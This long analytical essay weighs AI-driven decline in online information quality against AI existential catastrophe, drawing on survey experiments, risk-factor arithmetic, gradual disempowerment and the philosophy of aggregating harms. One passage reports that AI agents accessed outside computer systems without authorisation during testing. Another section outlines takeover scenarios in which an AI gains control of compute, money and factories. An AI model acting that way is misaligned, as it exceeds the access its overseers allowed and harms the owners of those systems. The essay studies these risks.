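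In the invented example of the declining web, extinction had the larger expected harm at any probability above about 0.002% over twenty years. Extending the example to 2100 raises that threshold to roughly 0.008%. The superforecasters' median is 0.38%, so extinction would still be the larger expected harm if that figure were ten times too high, but not if it were a hundred times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor say that even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates. That would be enough to make the web's decline the larger harm in this example, which counts only deaths and only people alive today, but nobody knows whether they are right.

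A reader who commented on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary. The reader added that governments should also check that their policies would still help if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the essay that those who want restrictions must justify their risk estimates, because a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle could be a good reason not to ban a model, but it doesn't change the model's expected harm. Because it concerns the use of state power, it also has little bearing on a foundation or a researcher choosing what to work on.

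### No precedent

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the probability is unknown. Less careful critics tend to treat a disaster that has never happened as unlikely. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* contrasted "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with "actual risks". *Big bang, low bar* is partly a reply to that editorial and discusses how low the bar for taking a risk seriously should be.

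How much a clean record tells us depends on how many times the disaster could have happened. If something has gone well a hundred times out of a hundred, the true risk each time could still be as high as 3% by the usual statistical standard (a 3% risk would produce such a record about one time in twenty). After ten successes out of ten, it could be 26%. Nobody has yet run a system that outperforms people at nearly everything, so the number of relevant trials is zero and the record is no evidence at all. Nor could anyone ever look back on an example of human extinction. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, accepts that projecting from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but observes that this estimate would describe today's technology, not the systems people fear.

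This reply answers one argument that the probability of catastrophe is low, but it gives no reason to think the probability is high. Alien invasions have no precedent either, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, and governments reasonably spend little on preparing for them. The case for worrying more about AI than about aliens has to rest on reasons to think that people are building such systems and might lose control of them.

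In 2026, AI agents from more than one company accessed outside computer systems without authorisation. The disclosed damage was limited, according to Scientific American. These events show that capable systems can act outside the limits their developers set, which sceptics could previously call hypothetical. They also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from gradual testing, which depends on tests catching failures safely. The failures did show up in tests, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the agents reached other people's computers during those tests.

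The incidents do not show that an AI system has the goal of gaining power for itself, that it could resist a determined effort to shut it down, or that it could kill large numbers of people. They are also too few and too mild to be used to calculate the chance of a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes once-theoretical arguments as "now being borne out by reality" and says loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. The first claim is fair for the early steps of the argument, but the timescale is still a judgment.

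### Severity or priority?

Most of the case for present harms is about what to do first. The table shows which of the terms used for ranking each argument bears on, and how well the argument applies to the loss of information quality.

| Argument | What it bears on | How well it fits information loss |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is already happening | Probability, and so expected harm | Fairly well, though people dispute how far the decline has gone |
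| We know who the victims are | Whom we owe help, which affects priority | Poorly, because the harm is spread thinly |
| We know the remedies | What a budget can achieve, which affects priority | Partly, since labels on single documents miss the effects of volume |
| Catastrophe probabilities have no sound basis | How far to trust one side's expected harm | It concerns the catastrophe only |

Nothing in the table shows that the decline of the web is worse than mass death. Narayanan and Kapoor more or less concede this when they write that the systemic harms are extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential".

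A footnote in the DAIR statement comes closer to a claim about severity. It objects that the pause letter listed eugenics, a real practice with real victims, as only "potentially catastrophic". The complaint is that judging harms by whether they threaten humanity's survival undercounts what powerful people do to weaker ones. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly argues that the immediate consequences of AI would be much more significant in poorer countries, and it cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate large language models. These are good reasons to give a harm more weight when it falls on people who are already badly off. But that weight would have to be very large to rank bad information above a disaster that kills millions, and such a disaster would probably kill the poor in large numbers too.

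Supporters of the argument from known remedies seldom discuss how uncertain the effects of those remedies are. Someone who doubts that a safety programme could cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.9% should also ask how much a programme to clean up the web would achieve. We can see a harm without knowing what causes it or how much a given sum would reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that it is fairly easy to trace the harm from a self-driving car crash to the product, but extremely hard to attribute social harms to social media's recommendation algorithms, and that the research is still inconclusive and contested.

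Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability of a society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue that a government needs a stronger justification for acting against anticipated harms than against demonstrated ones, particularly if it restricts companies that did not cause the harm or bypasses normal lawmaking. They also accept that slow adoption of AI does not protect against criminals and terrorists, who do not have to reorganise a business before they attack. They write that AI-assisted hacking will put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA to make biological attacks harder. Because these measures guard against catastrophe, the dispute with people who fear extinction is partly about methods, and a government could follow much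 of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice without deciding which harm is worse.

A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that their essay's objections to drastic intervention do not apply to any law aimed at the harms of current systems, such as misinformation and deepfakes.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics often add that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues this about data centres and AI weapons, and accuses technology executives of getting rich in the meantime. The claim that these warnings divert attention is causal, so researchers can test it.

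In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for this distraction in individuals. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts differed in content but not in tone.

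Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they occurred. The last two ratings correspond closely to probability and severity. The table shows the effects of reading the existential headlines, with p-values adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Effect (β) | Adjusted p |
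|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
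| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines distracted people, their effects on ratings of immediate risks should be negative, but only one is. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 lower, a result that just misses the conventional 0.05 significance threshold after adjustment. The third experiment, which was larger, did not reproduce it. The evidence is mostly against distraction, but the second experiment's result is a reason not to consider the question settled.

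Participants in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and thought AI more capable of causing them. They rated the two about equal in impact. Taken literally, the similar impact ratings mean the public does not regard extinction as much worse than bias, misinformation or lost jobs, but a scale that stops at 10 may not have let participants express the difference.

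The experiments also have limits that matter for policy. Reading five headlines once is unlike living through years of news coverage. More importantly, the survey asked every participant about immediate harms, prompting people to consider harms they might otherwise not have thought of. In ordinary life, distraction would happen earlier, when an editor runs one story in place of another. People can also worry more about two things at once, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. Hoes put the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators'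 attention as an open question, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

### Attention and money

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined whether talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms. They broke this claim into four supposed effects: such talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms.

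Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings about extinction. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues grant that there may be some trade-offs, such as whether to spend effort on removing bias from training data. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so readers may want to check the reasoning especially carefully. Its main gap is that it cannot show what lawmakers would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

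The evidence on funding is similar. Swoboda and colleagues cite continued funding for AI ethics organisations and steady or growing search interest in AI ethics. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after the surge of publicity about extinction. A few grants are too little evidence to rule out that total funding would have grown faster without that publicity. Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, said in response to Hoes and Gilardi's paper that he had been wrong. He added that the fear of one policy coalition crowding out the other had not come true either.

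Politicians' attention to extinction risk has fallen as well as risen. The UK's 2023 summit concentrated on it, but Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that policymakers moved away from it at the Paris summit in 2025. Most of this evidence predates the incidents of 2026, which led to questions from Congress and a bill to ban superintelligence. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* (2026) doubts that the new warnings are marketing, because they could lead to pauses that cost the companies revenue. However, it does not measure how attention to other harms changed.

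When the two causes compete, it is often over specific policies. Narayanan and Kapoor favour openly available models because such models spread power and help defenders, but they acknowledge that openness could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They also list protecting the free press among the measures that would help whatever happens with AI. This work competes with preventing catastrophe for money and political time, but doing one does not undo the other.

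## The case that slow information loss can lead to catastrophe

Kasirzadeh argues that present harms could lead to an existential catastrophe, although people who fear extinction and people who put present harms first usually treat the two concerns as rivals. If she is right, someone who agrees with Parfit and Bostrom about how bad extinction would be could still worry a great deal about declining information quality online, because it might make extinction more likely.

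On this view, a catastrophe is the more severe outcome, but bad information may make one more likely. A comparison that counts only the direct damage from bad information leaves out that added risk.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Kasirzadeh calls the usual account of AI catastrophe the decisive hypothesis. In it, an AI system far more capable than people pursues a goal that conflicts with theirs. It gains control of computing power, money and factories, and each gain makes it harder to stop. The catastrophe has a single source and happens abruptly.

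Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions in different parts of society. The disruptions interact, and each leaves society less able to absorb the next. Eventually a triggering event causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

The mechanism comes from systems analysis, the study of how a disturbance in one component spreads to others. When a power station fails, its load moves to neighbouring stations, which may then fail as well. A grid can stop this early only if it still has spare capacity. Kasirzadeh thinks economies, governments and armed forces depend on one another in a similar way.

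### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis by imagining the world of 2040 in a scenario she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The table shows what has gone wrong before the final crisis and where information degradation contributes.

| Condition | The world in 2040 | Role of information degradation |
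|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make reasoned public debate nearly impossible | Central: people who fall for one falsehood become easier to deceive again |
| Insecurity | Criminals turn household devices against power grids, laboratories with little expertise design pathogens, and people struggle to verify documents or even messages from friends | Central to the loss of verification, but not to the other two |
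| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Democracies monitor citizens much as authoritarian states do, and people censor themselves | Indirect: fewer people say what they know |
| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of global wealth | Very small |
| Rights infringement | AI systems profile people unfairly, and fear of monitoring discourages dissent | Indirect, again through self-censorship |

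The collapse then happens in five steps:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. Blackouts disrupt essential services, financial markets crash, and people riot.
3. The distrust that years of deepfakes and disinformation have built up turns into wider unrest and hinders attempts to restore order.
4. AI systems that used to make only minor errors begin to fail in healthcare and communications.
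5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

Bad information is one contributor among several in Kasirzadeh's scenario. It erodes trust before the first step and makes recovery harder at the third. In a healthy information environment, the cyberattack would still happen and the grids would still go down, but people would be more likely to believe officials who told them when the power would return. If the attack never came, the world of 2040 would be miserable, but nothing in the scenario shows that it would collapse. The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh gives no probability for any of its steps.

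### Counting bad information as a risk factor

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) offers a way to include contributors to catastrophe in a ranking of risks. An existential risk factor, as EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines it, increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor decreases it. Ord suggests looking for risk factors among whatever strains humanity or its ability to make good decisions. Widespread bad information fits that description well.

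Ord's own example is war between great powers. He puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, and guesses that about a tenth of it would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not fight one another. That tenth is about 1.7 percentage points. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* gives his estimate as more than a percentage point. On Ord's figures, great-power war contributes more risk than most individual hazards, even if no such war could wipe out humanity directly.

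The same method works for information. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 9% if people have good information and 10% if they have bad information, divided among hazards as follows. All the figures are invented.

| Hazard | With good information | With bad information |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Engineered pandemics | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Nuclear war | 0.8% | 0.9% |
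| Everything else | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Total | 9.0% | 10.0% |

Bad information accounts for one percentage point. It therefore outranks nuclear war, which contributes 0.9 points, but not AI or engineered pandemics.

These contributions overlap, so they cannot be added together. Of the one point of risk attributed to bad information, 0.4 is also attributed to AI, and making AI safe would remove that part of the case for repairing the web. The full point is the difference in risk between good and bad information, so a programme that closed a tenth of that gap might lower the risk by about 0.1 points.

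If the catastrophe is extinction, the full percentage point of risk outweighs the direct deaths in the earlier example of the declining web by several hundred times. So for anyone who accepts this method, the web's direct harm hardly affects the ranking.

Nobody can observe an effect this small. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of extinction, and a small change in that probability is even harder to estimate. It is also uncertain whether the effect would raise or lower the risk. Ord allows that some factors raise risk over part of their range and lower it over another part. Worse information could lower risk in some cases, because an attacker who can't find good instructions for making a pathogen is less dangerous. AI might also improve what people know. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, expect that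 well-calibrated AI agents could strengthen collective decision-making, while badly designed ones could weaken people's skills and distort shared knowledge. In the first case, AI's effect on information would be a security factor.

### Poor information in a crisis

Bad information could raise the chance of catastrophe by weakening a society's response to some other threat. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, use "epistemic security" to mean a society's ability to protect how it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. They ran workshops on invented crises and argued that democracies need epistemic security in order to act together against a pandemic or climate change. The threats they list include media that put attention ahead of truth and closed communities that reject unwelcome evidence, neither of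 which requires anyone to lie.

A small loss of trust can sometimes make a large difference, as another invented example shows. Suppose each person who catches a new disease would infect four others if no one were vaccinated, and that a vaccine gives complete protection. If 80% of people accept the vaccine, each case leads to 0.8 new ones on average, and the outbreak dies out. If rumours reduce acceptance to 70%, each case leads to 1.2 new ones, and the outbreak grows. Starting from a thousand cases, the tenth round of infection would bring about 107 new cases at 80% acceptance and 6,200 at 70%. The outbreak grows only when acceptance is below 75%, so a fall from 95% to 85% would still leave it shrinking.

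In September 2025, the think tank Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security brought together 30 experts to work through four imagined crises, including a collapse of the British banking system. Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, describes how the collapse might happen. Hostile states spread exaggerated but plausible stories about British banks. Investigators uncover small, real thefts from accounts, and propagandists present them as proof of a cover-up. Panic spreads through messaging apps and deepfakes of trusted financial figures, and the banks' systems cannot cope with the withdrawals. When one bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, the public takes this as confirmation that the whole system is failing.

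Seger cites two precedents. In 2019, false rumours on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, which was solvent. The rumours were believable partly because the bank's share price had fallen. In 2024, officials were slow to release facts about a violent attack in Southport, and invented stories about the attacker's identity helped set off riots.

Both cases support the mechanism, but on a small scale. A national banking collapse could easily cost more than $100 billion, which would make it a catastrophe by the Delphi study's financial example. It would not come close to ending civilisation. Seger says that if the scenario has not yet happened, it is because "the right combination of factors has not yet aligned". That may be true, but it could be said of almost any imagined disaster, so it gives no reason to think this one is likely.

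### Rulers who stay in power

Bad information could also help a government hold on to power indefinitely. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggests thinking less about "P(doom)", the estimated probability that AI will wipe out humanity or cause some comparable catastrophe, and more about "P(dystopia)". He is particularly worried about governments that use AI surveillance to stay in power.

Such a dystopia could start with the economics of news. AI summaries answer readers' questions, so fewer readers visit publishers' sites and publishers lose advertising income. They put up paywalls and block the programs that gather text for AI systems. Propagandists leave their pages open, and AI systems come to depend on whatever is free. Some audits of AI answers have already found this pattern. Accurate information then goes mainly to people who can pay for it, while a few companies decide what everyone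 else sees. Those companies have good reason to cooperate with a government that can hurt them, and the government can use their help to hide its failures and divide its opponents.

This story is easier to tell than a story about extinction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from an AI company in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, said on a *New York Times* podcast that the concrete scenario was "actually a tough question". But being easy to tell doesn't make a story probable. If the dystopia requires six steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the chance that all six happen is about 26%.

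How bad the dystopia would be depends mostly on whether people could ever end it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies the failure of democratic institutions under sustained disinformation as a catastrophic risk, from which society could eventually recover, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential one. Bostrom's argument about future generations would apply to such a regime almost as strongly as to extinction, since billions of people might live under it for as long as humanity lasts.

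Controlling information is unlikely to make a regime permanent by itself. Soldiers can refuse orders, rulers can die without agreed successors, and citizens may learn that people in other countries live better. AI would have to remove most of these threats too, and probably everywhere at once.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how AI might remove several of those limits without any system trying to seize power. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Even an autocrat needs officials and soldiers, so he must keep at least some of the population on his side.

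As AI does more of the work, people lose this leverage. States that live on oil revenue already show a mild version of the problem, because rulers who don't depend on taxing their citizens have less reason to listen to them. A government that taxed AI companies' profits and policed the streets with machines would need its citizens even less. It might also predict and stop a revolt before the revolt could put any pressure on it.

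Competition pushes firms and governments to replace people with AI when it is cheaper or better, because those that refuse fall behind. The resulting losses of human influence reinforce each other, since companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but no longer steer events, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may struggle to meet basic needs. They think the process could end in a permanent loss of human influence, which they would count as an existential catastrophe even if people survived.

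Information quality matters most in their account of culture, which treats ideas and practices as competing for people to adopt them. An ideology that ruins its followers can do only limited harm, because it eventually runs out of followers. But if AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to one another, a destructive ideology no longer needs human followers to survive. AI could also develop persuasive versions of it faster than societies learn to resist them.

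The main cause of disempowerment, though, is that human work stops mattering, and this could happen even if every page on the web were accurate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a gradual loss of control in which AI displaces workers until people cannot afford what they need to survive. Bad information has no obvious role in that pathway. Kulveit and colleagues therefore support the claim that a slow process can be existential better than the claim that information loss would be the cause. Bad information could still make the process harder to stop, because people are unlikely to defend influence they don't know they are losing.

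Their argument also raises a problem for anyone who wants governments to repair the web. A state that protects its citizens from harmful AI content gains power over what they see, which would be very useful to a regime that wanted to stay in power forever. When the state fixes a problem in culture this way, everyone depends more on the state remaining trustworthy, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Labels that show where content came from probably pose less of this danger than rules about what people may publish.

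### Definitions and missing thresholds

The accumulative hypothesis can fit Ord's requirement of a single decisive event, because Kasirzadeh's scenario includes one, the collapse that follows the blackouts. Ord can count everything that made the collapse more likely as a risk factor. He and Kasirzadeh could agree on every probability and differ only over which part of the scenario to call the catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment fits Bostrom's definition easily but Ord's less so, because there may be no particular day on which it happens.

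A more serious problem is that Kasirzadeh does not say how much damage a society can take before it becomes likely to collapse. She suggests setting thresholds with risk assessments, historical trends, expert judgment and regular monitoring, but leaves that for other work. Without thresholds, it is hard to know what would count against the hypothesis. If the quality of online information declined for ten years and nothing collapsed, a supporter could reply that it had not yet declined enough.

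Kasirzadeh responds to the related objection that the model is too complex to be useful by saying that real societies are complex. She argues that monitoring and computer simulations could reveal early warning signs. This is a good reason to do the research, but until someone has done it, we can't use the hypothesis to estimate the expected harm from the decline of the web. The vaccine example had a usable threshold because epidemiologists can calculate the share of people who must be immune, but nobody has an equivalent figure for trust in news or the reliability of search results.

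### How much the trigger explains

Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile enough society. But her scenario uses a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A reader could therefore conclude that the attack explains almost all of the outcome and the polluted information environment very little.

That conclusion would be premature, because the risk of collapse is the chance of an attack multiplied by the chance that society fails to recover from it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such an attack this century, and that it would cause permanent collapse 1% of the time in a resilient society and 5% of the time in a fragile one. The chance of collapse is then 0.1% and 0.5%, respectively. Making the fragile society resilient would remove 80% of its risk, and preventing the attack would remove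 all of it. These shares add up to more than 100% because the fragile society's additional risk requires both an attack and fragility. Priorities therefore depend on which cause is easier to change.

But the example assumes that fragility makes collapse five times as likely, and there is little evidence for any such figure. It also doesn't specify how much of the fragility comes from bad information. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, mass unemployment and surveillance also weaken society, perhaps much more than bad information does.

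### Resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat the public as passive. People have often resisted new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and screenwriters' unions have used strikes and bargaining to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also doubts that people would lose influence in the same way everywhere, because the European Union, the United States and China have such different institutions.

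The objection is slightly too strong when applied to Kasirzadeh. Her graph of the accumulative path zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she mentions feedback that holds a crisis in check until it passes a critical point. But she doesn't explain what produces the recoveries or how large they might be, so Jedlička is right that the scenario leaves out much of what people would do. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but expect that AI-assisted policing could prevent it.

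People can resist only if they find out what is happening and at least roughly agree on who is responsible. A society with poor information would therefore be slower to correct itself, which strengthens the case for treating information loss as a risk factor. But resistance doesn't guarantee safety. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and argues that conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could itself be extremely disruptive.

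### Whether past survival is reassuring

Societies have lived with rumour, censorship and ignorance for most of history, and humanity survived even when some civilisations collapsed. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, so a crisis can no longer stay in one region, and gives COVID-19 as an example. The comparison is partly fair, but connections also let help and knowledge travel, and the world did not collapse during the pandemic.

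Kulveit and colleagues give another reason not to rely on history. Even the worst past regimes and ideologies needed people, so they tended to fail if they could not meet basic human needs. That limit would disappear if machines could keep such a system running. This argument depends on AI replacing people almost completely, so it does not show that today's web is more dangerous than past propaganda.

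Seger (2023) argues in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk) that the level of epistemic security a society needs to prepare for and respond to crises is rising. A society could therefore become less safe even if its information were no worse than before. Fourteenth-century Europeans did not know what caused the Black Death, which killed about a third of them, but humanity survived. People facing an engineered pathogen or a false report of a nuclear attack might have much less room for error.

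This answers the claim that past survival proves we are safe, but it does not show that we are in danger. International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* grants that in one respect the world is more epistemically secure than ever, because science keeps finding answers to threats that once killed huge numbers, and modern communications can spread those answers quickly. A society's need for knowledge and its ability to acquire it are both growing. Seger's argument supports a high ranking for information loss only if the need is growing faster than the ability, or if the ability could fall and not recover, as in knowledge collapse.

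## The case against a single ranking

People who put extinction first, people who put present harms first, and people who see bad information as a cause of catastrophe mostly assume that enough evidence would show which of the two harms is greater. There are philosophical reasons to doubt this. Bad information usually harms each person a little, while a catastrophe kills people, and it is not obvious that many small harms can together be as bad as a death. Knowledge and life may also be so different that neither loss is greater. A more practical objection is that governments and foundations can decide what to do without ranking the harms.

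### Five billion hours

Suppose five billion people each lose one hour a year to unreliable search results, either checking claims or acting on wrong ones. An eighty-year life lasts about 700,000 hours, so the total loss is about 7,100 lifetimes a year. A single ranking requires deciding whether that is as bad as 7,100 deaths.

People who die in a disaster have usually lived part of their lives already. If they had forty years left on average, five billion hours would equal the time lost in about 14,300 deaths. But an hour spent checking a claim is not as bad as an hour of life lost, and if it is half as bad, the equivalent is again about 7,100 deaths.

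At that rate, the decline of the web would be as severe as the disaster that kills five million people if each of the five billion people lost about 700 hours to it. Over twenty years, that is 35 hours a year, or just under six minutes a day. Bad search results could plausibly waste that much time, so the answer to the question about 7,100 deaths matters a good deal.

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, accepts sums of this kind. Writing for consequentialists, who judge acts by how good or bad their outcomes are, he argues that enough mild headaches would be worse than one death. Enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, and enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle. The comparisons continue up to some terrible injury, perhaps a mutilation, which is worse than one death if enough people suffer it. If "worse than" is transitive (when A is worse than B and B is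 worse than C, A is worse than C), then some number of headaches is worse than a death.

Someone who dislikes this conclusion could avoid it by claiming that one death is worse than any number of lesser misfortunes. But then one death would be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. The alternative is to deny that "worse than" is transitive. Norcross illustrates this with a runaway trolley whose driver must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion mild headaches. If the death is less bad than the broken legs, the broken legs are less bad than the headaches, and the headaches are less bad than the death, then the driver has no best option.

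Norcross adds that most people already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very probably save many lives each year, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. He examines eight possible differences between this case and the headaches, and rejects them all. For example, drivers may have accepted the risk, but children in the back seat and people who die from exhaust fumes have not. Norcross asks readers who think the limit should be 50 whether they would also accept 30, or a ban on private cars. His argument shows that common opinion is inconsistent, but people could fix this by giving up convenience.

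A later paper, *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998), reaches the same conclusion with an argument about risk. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, because about five of them would die. If it is also better for those five million people to run that risk than for each to have a headache for a day, then five million such headaches are worse than one death.

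The same reasoning applies to lost hours. For someone with forty years left, a one-in-a-million risk of death shortens expected life by about 21 minutes, so it could make sense to take that risk to save an hour. If all five billion people did this, about 5,000 of them would die, although each had made a reasonable choice. An opponent can reply that taking a small risk to save your own time is very different from letting someone else die to save it.

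### When the single harms are too unequal

The best-known case against adding up small harms comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), quoted in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006). Equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on the arm of a man named Jones and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, we would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. If a billion people were watching, they would lose 250 million hours in total, or about 360 lifetimes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones now rather than wait for the match to end.

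Scanlon, a contractualist, holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, people may object to a principle only for reasons that single individuals have, so the viewers cannot pool their complaints. No viewer has a complaint as strong as Jones's. Parfit thought contractualists should drop this restriction. Without it, the viewers could appeal to their combined complaints.

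The Jones case is less decisive than it looks. Someone who judges by total harm might also rescue Jones, because a general rule of helping people in agony could have the best results. Bertram also doubts that most people share Scanlon's conviction.

Refusing to add up harms at all would also be hard to defend, since it would mean saving one person from death rather than any number of people from paralysis. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a compromise that philosophers call limited aggregation. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets out Voorhoeve's rule, which in outline works like this:

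1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. Claims compete if nobody can satisfy them all.
2. A claim is stronger the more the help would improve the person's life, and the worse off the person would be without it.
3. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
4. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

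The answer then depends on how serious a harm must be before many cases of it can outweigh a death. Voorhoeve, in *Why sore throats don’t aggregate against a life, but arms do*, proposes a test based on what a person may do when choosing between avoiding a harm to themselves and saving a stranger's life. A person must save the stranger rather than avoid a sore throat, so no number of sore throats can outweigh a life. But a person may keep an arm rather than save the stranger, so enough lost arms can outweigh a death. The philosopher Frances Kamm sets the threshold much higher, and has argued that even 10,000 cases of paraplegia cannot outweigh one death. Voorhoeve calls it absurd to expect a national health service to follow that rule.

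Nobody may let a stranger die to save an hour, so by Voorhoeve's test five billion lost hours count for nothing against even one death, let alone 7,100. But six minutes a day for twenty years adds up to 700 hours, about four months of full-time work, and many people would think it admirable but not obligatory to give up that much time to save a stranger. If they are right, the claims are relevant and we have to add them up. Limited aggregation therefore gives different answers depending on whether we measure the loss by the year or over the whole period. The whole period seems the better choice for a programme that would repair the web for twenty years, since that is what the programme offers each person.

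Limited aggregation has influenced proposals for real budgets. Voorhoeve's *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives* describes a 2006 proposal by a Dutch advisory council on public health that the state should not pay to relieve minor burdens. For more serious illnesses, the council suggested paying up to €80,000 multiplied by the burden of the illness, on a scale from 0 (no health problems) to 1 (death), for each year of healthy life gained. An illness with a burden of 0.25 would therefore justify up to €20,000 per healthy year gained. A similar information policy would ignore wasted minutes and concentrate on people whom bad information seriously harms, such as patients who take the wrong drug.

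### Objections to limited aggregation

Tomlin's main objection is that real groups are mixed. Suppose we can save either one person from death or ten people from severe impairment, and we should save the ten. We then add ten people with a mild impairment to each side. A mild impairment is relevant to a severe one but not to death. If we compare each claim with the strongest claim on the other side, the mild impairments count on the dying person's side but not on the other. This could change the decision, even though we added the same thing to both sides. Joe Horton has posed a related problem, which he calls a fatal dilemma, and Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* defends limited aggregation against it.

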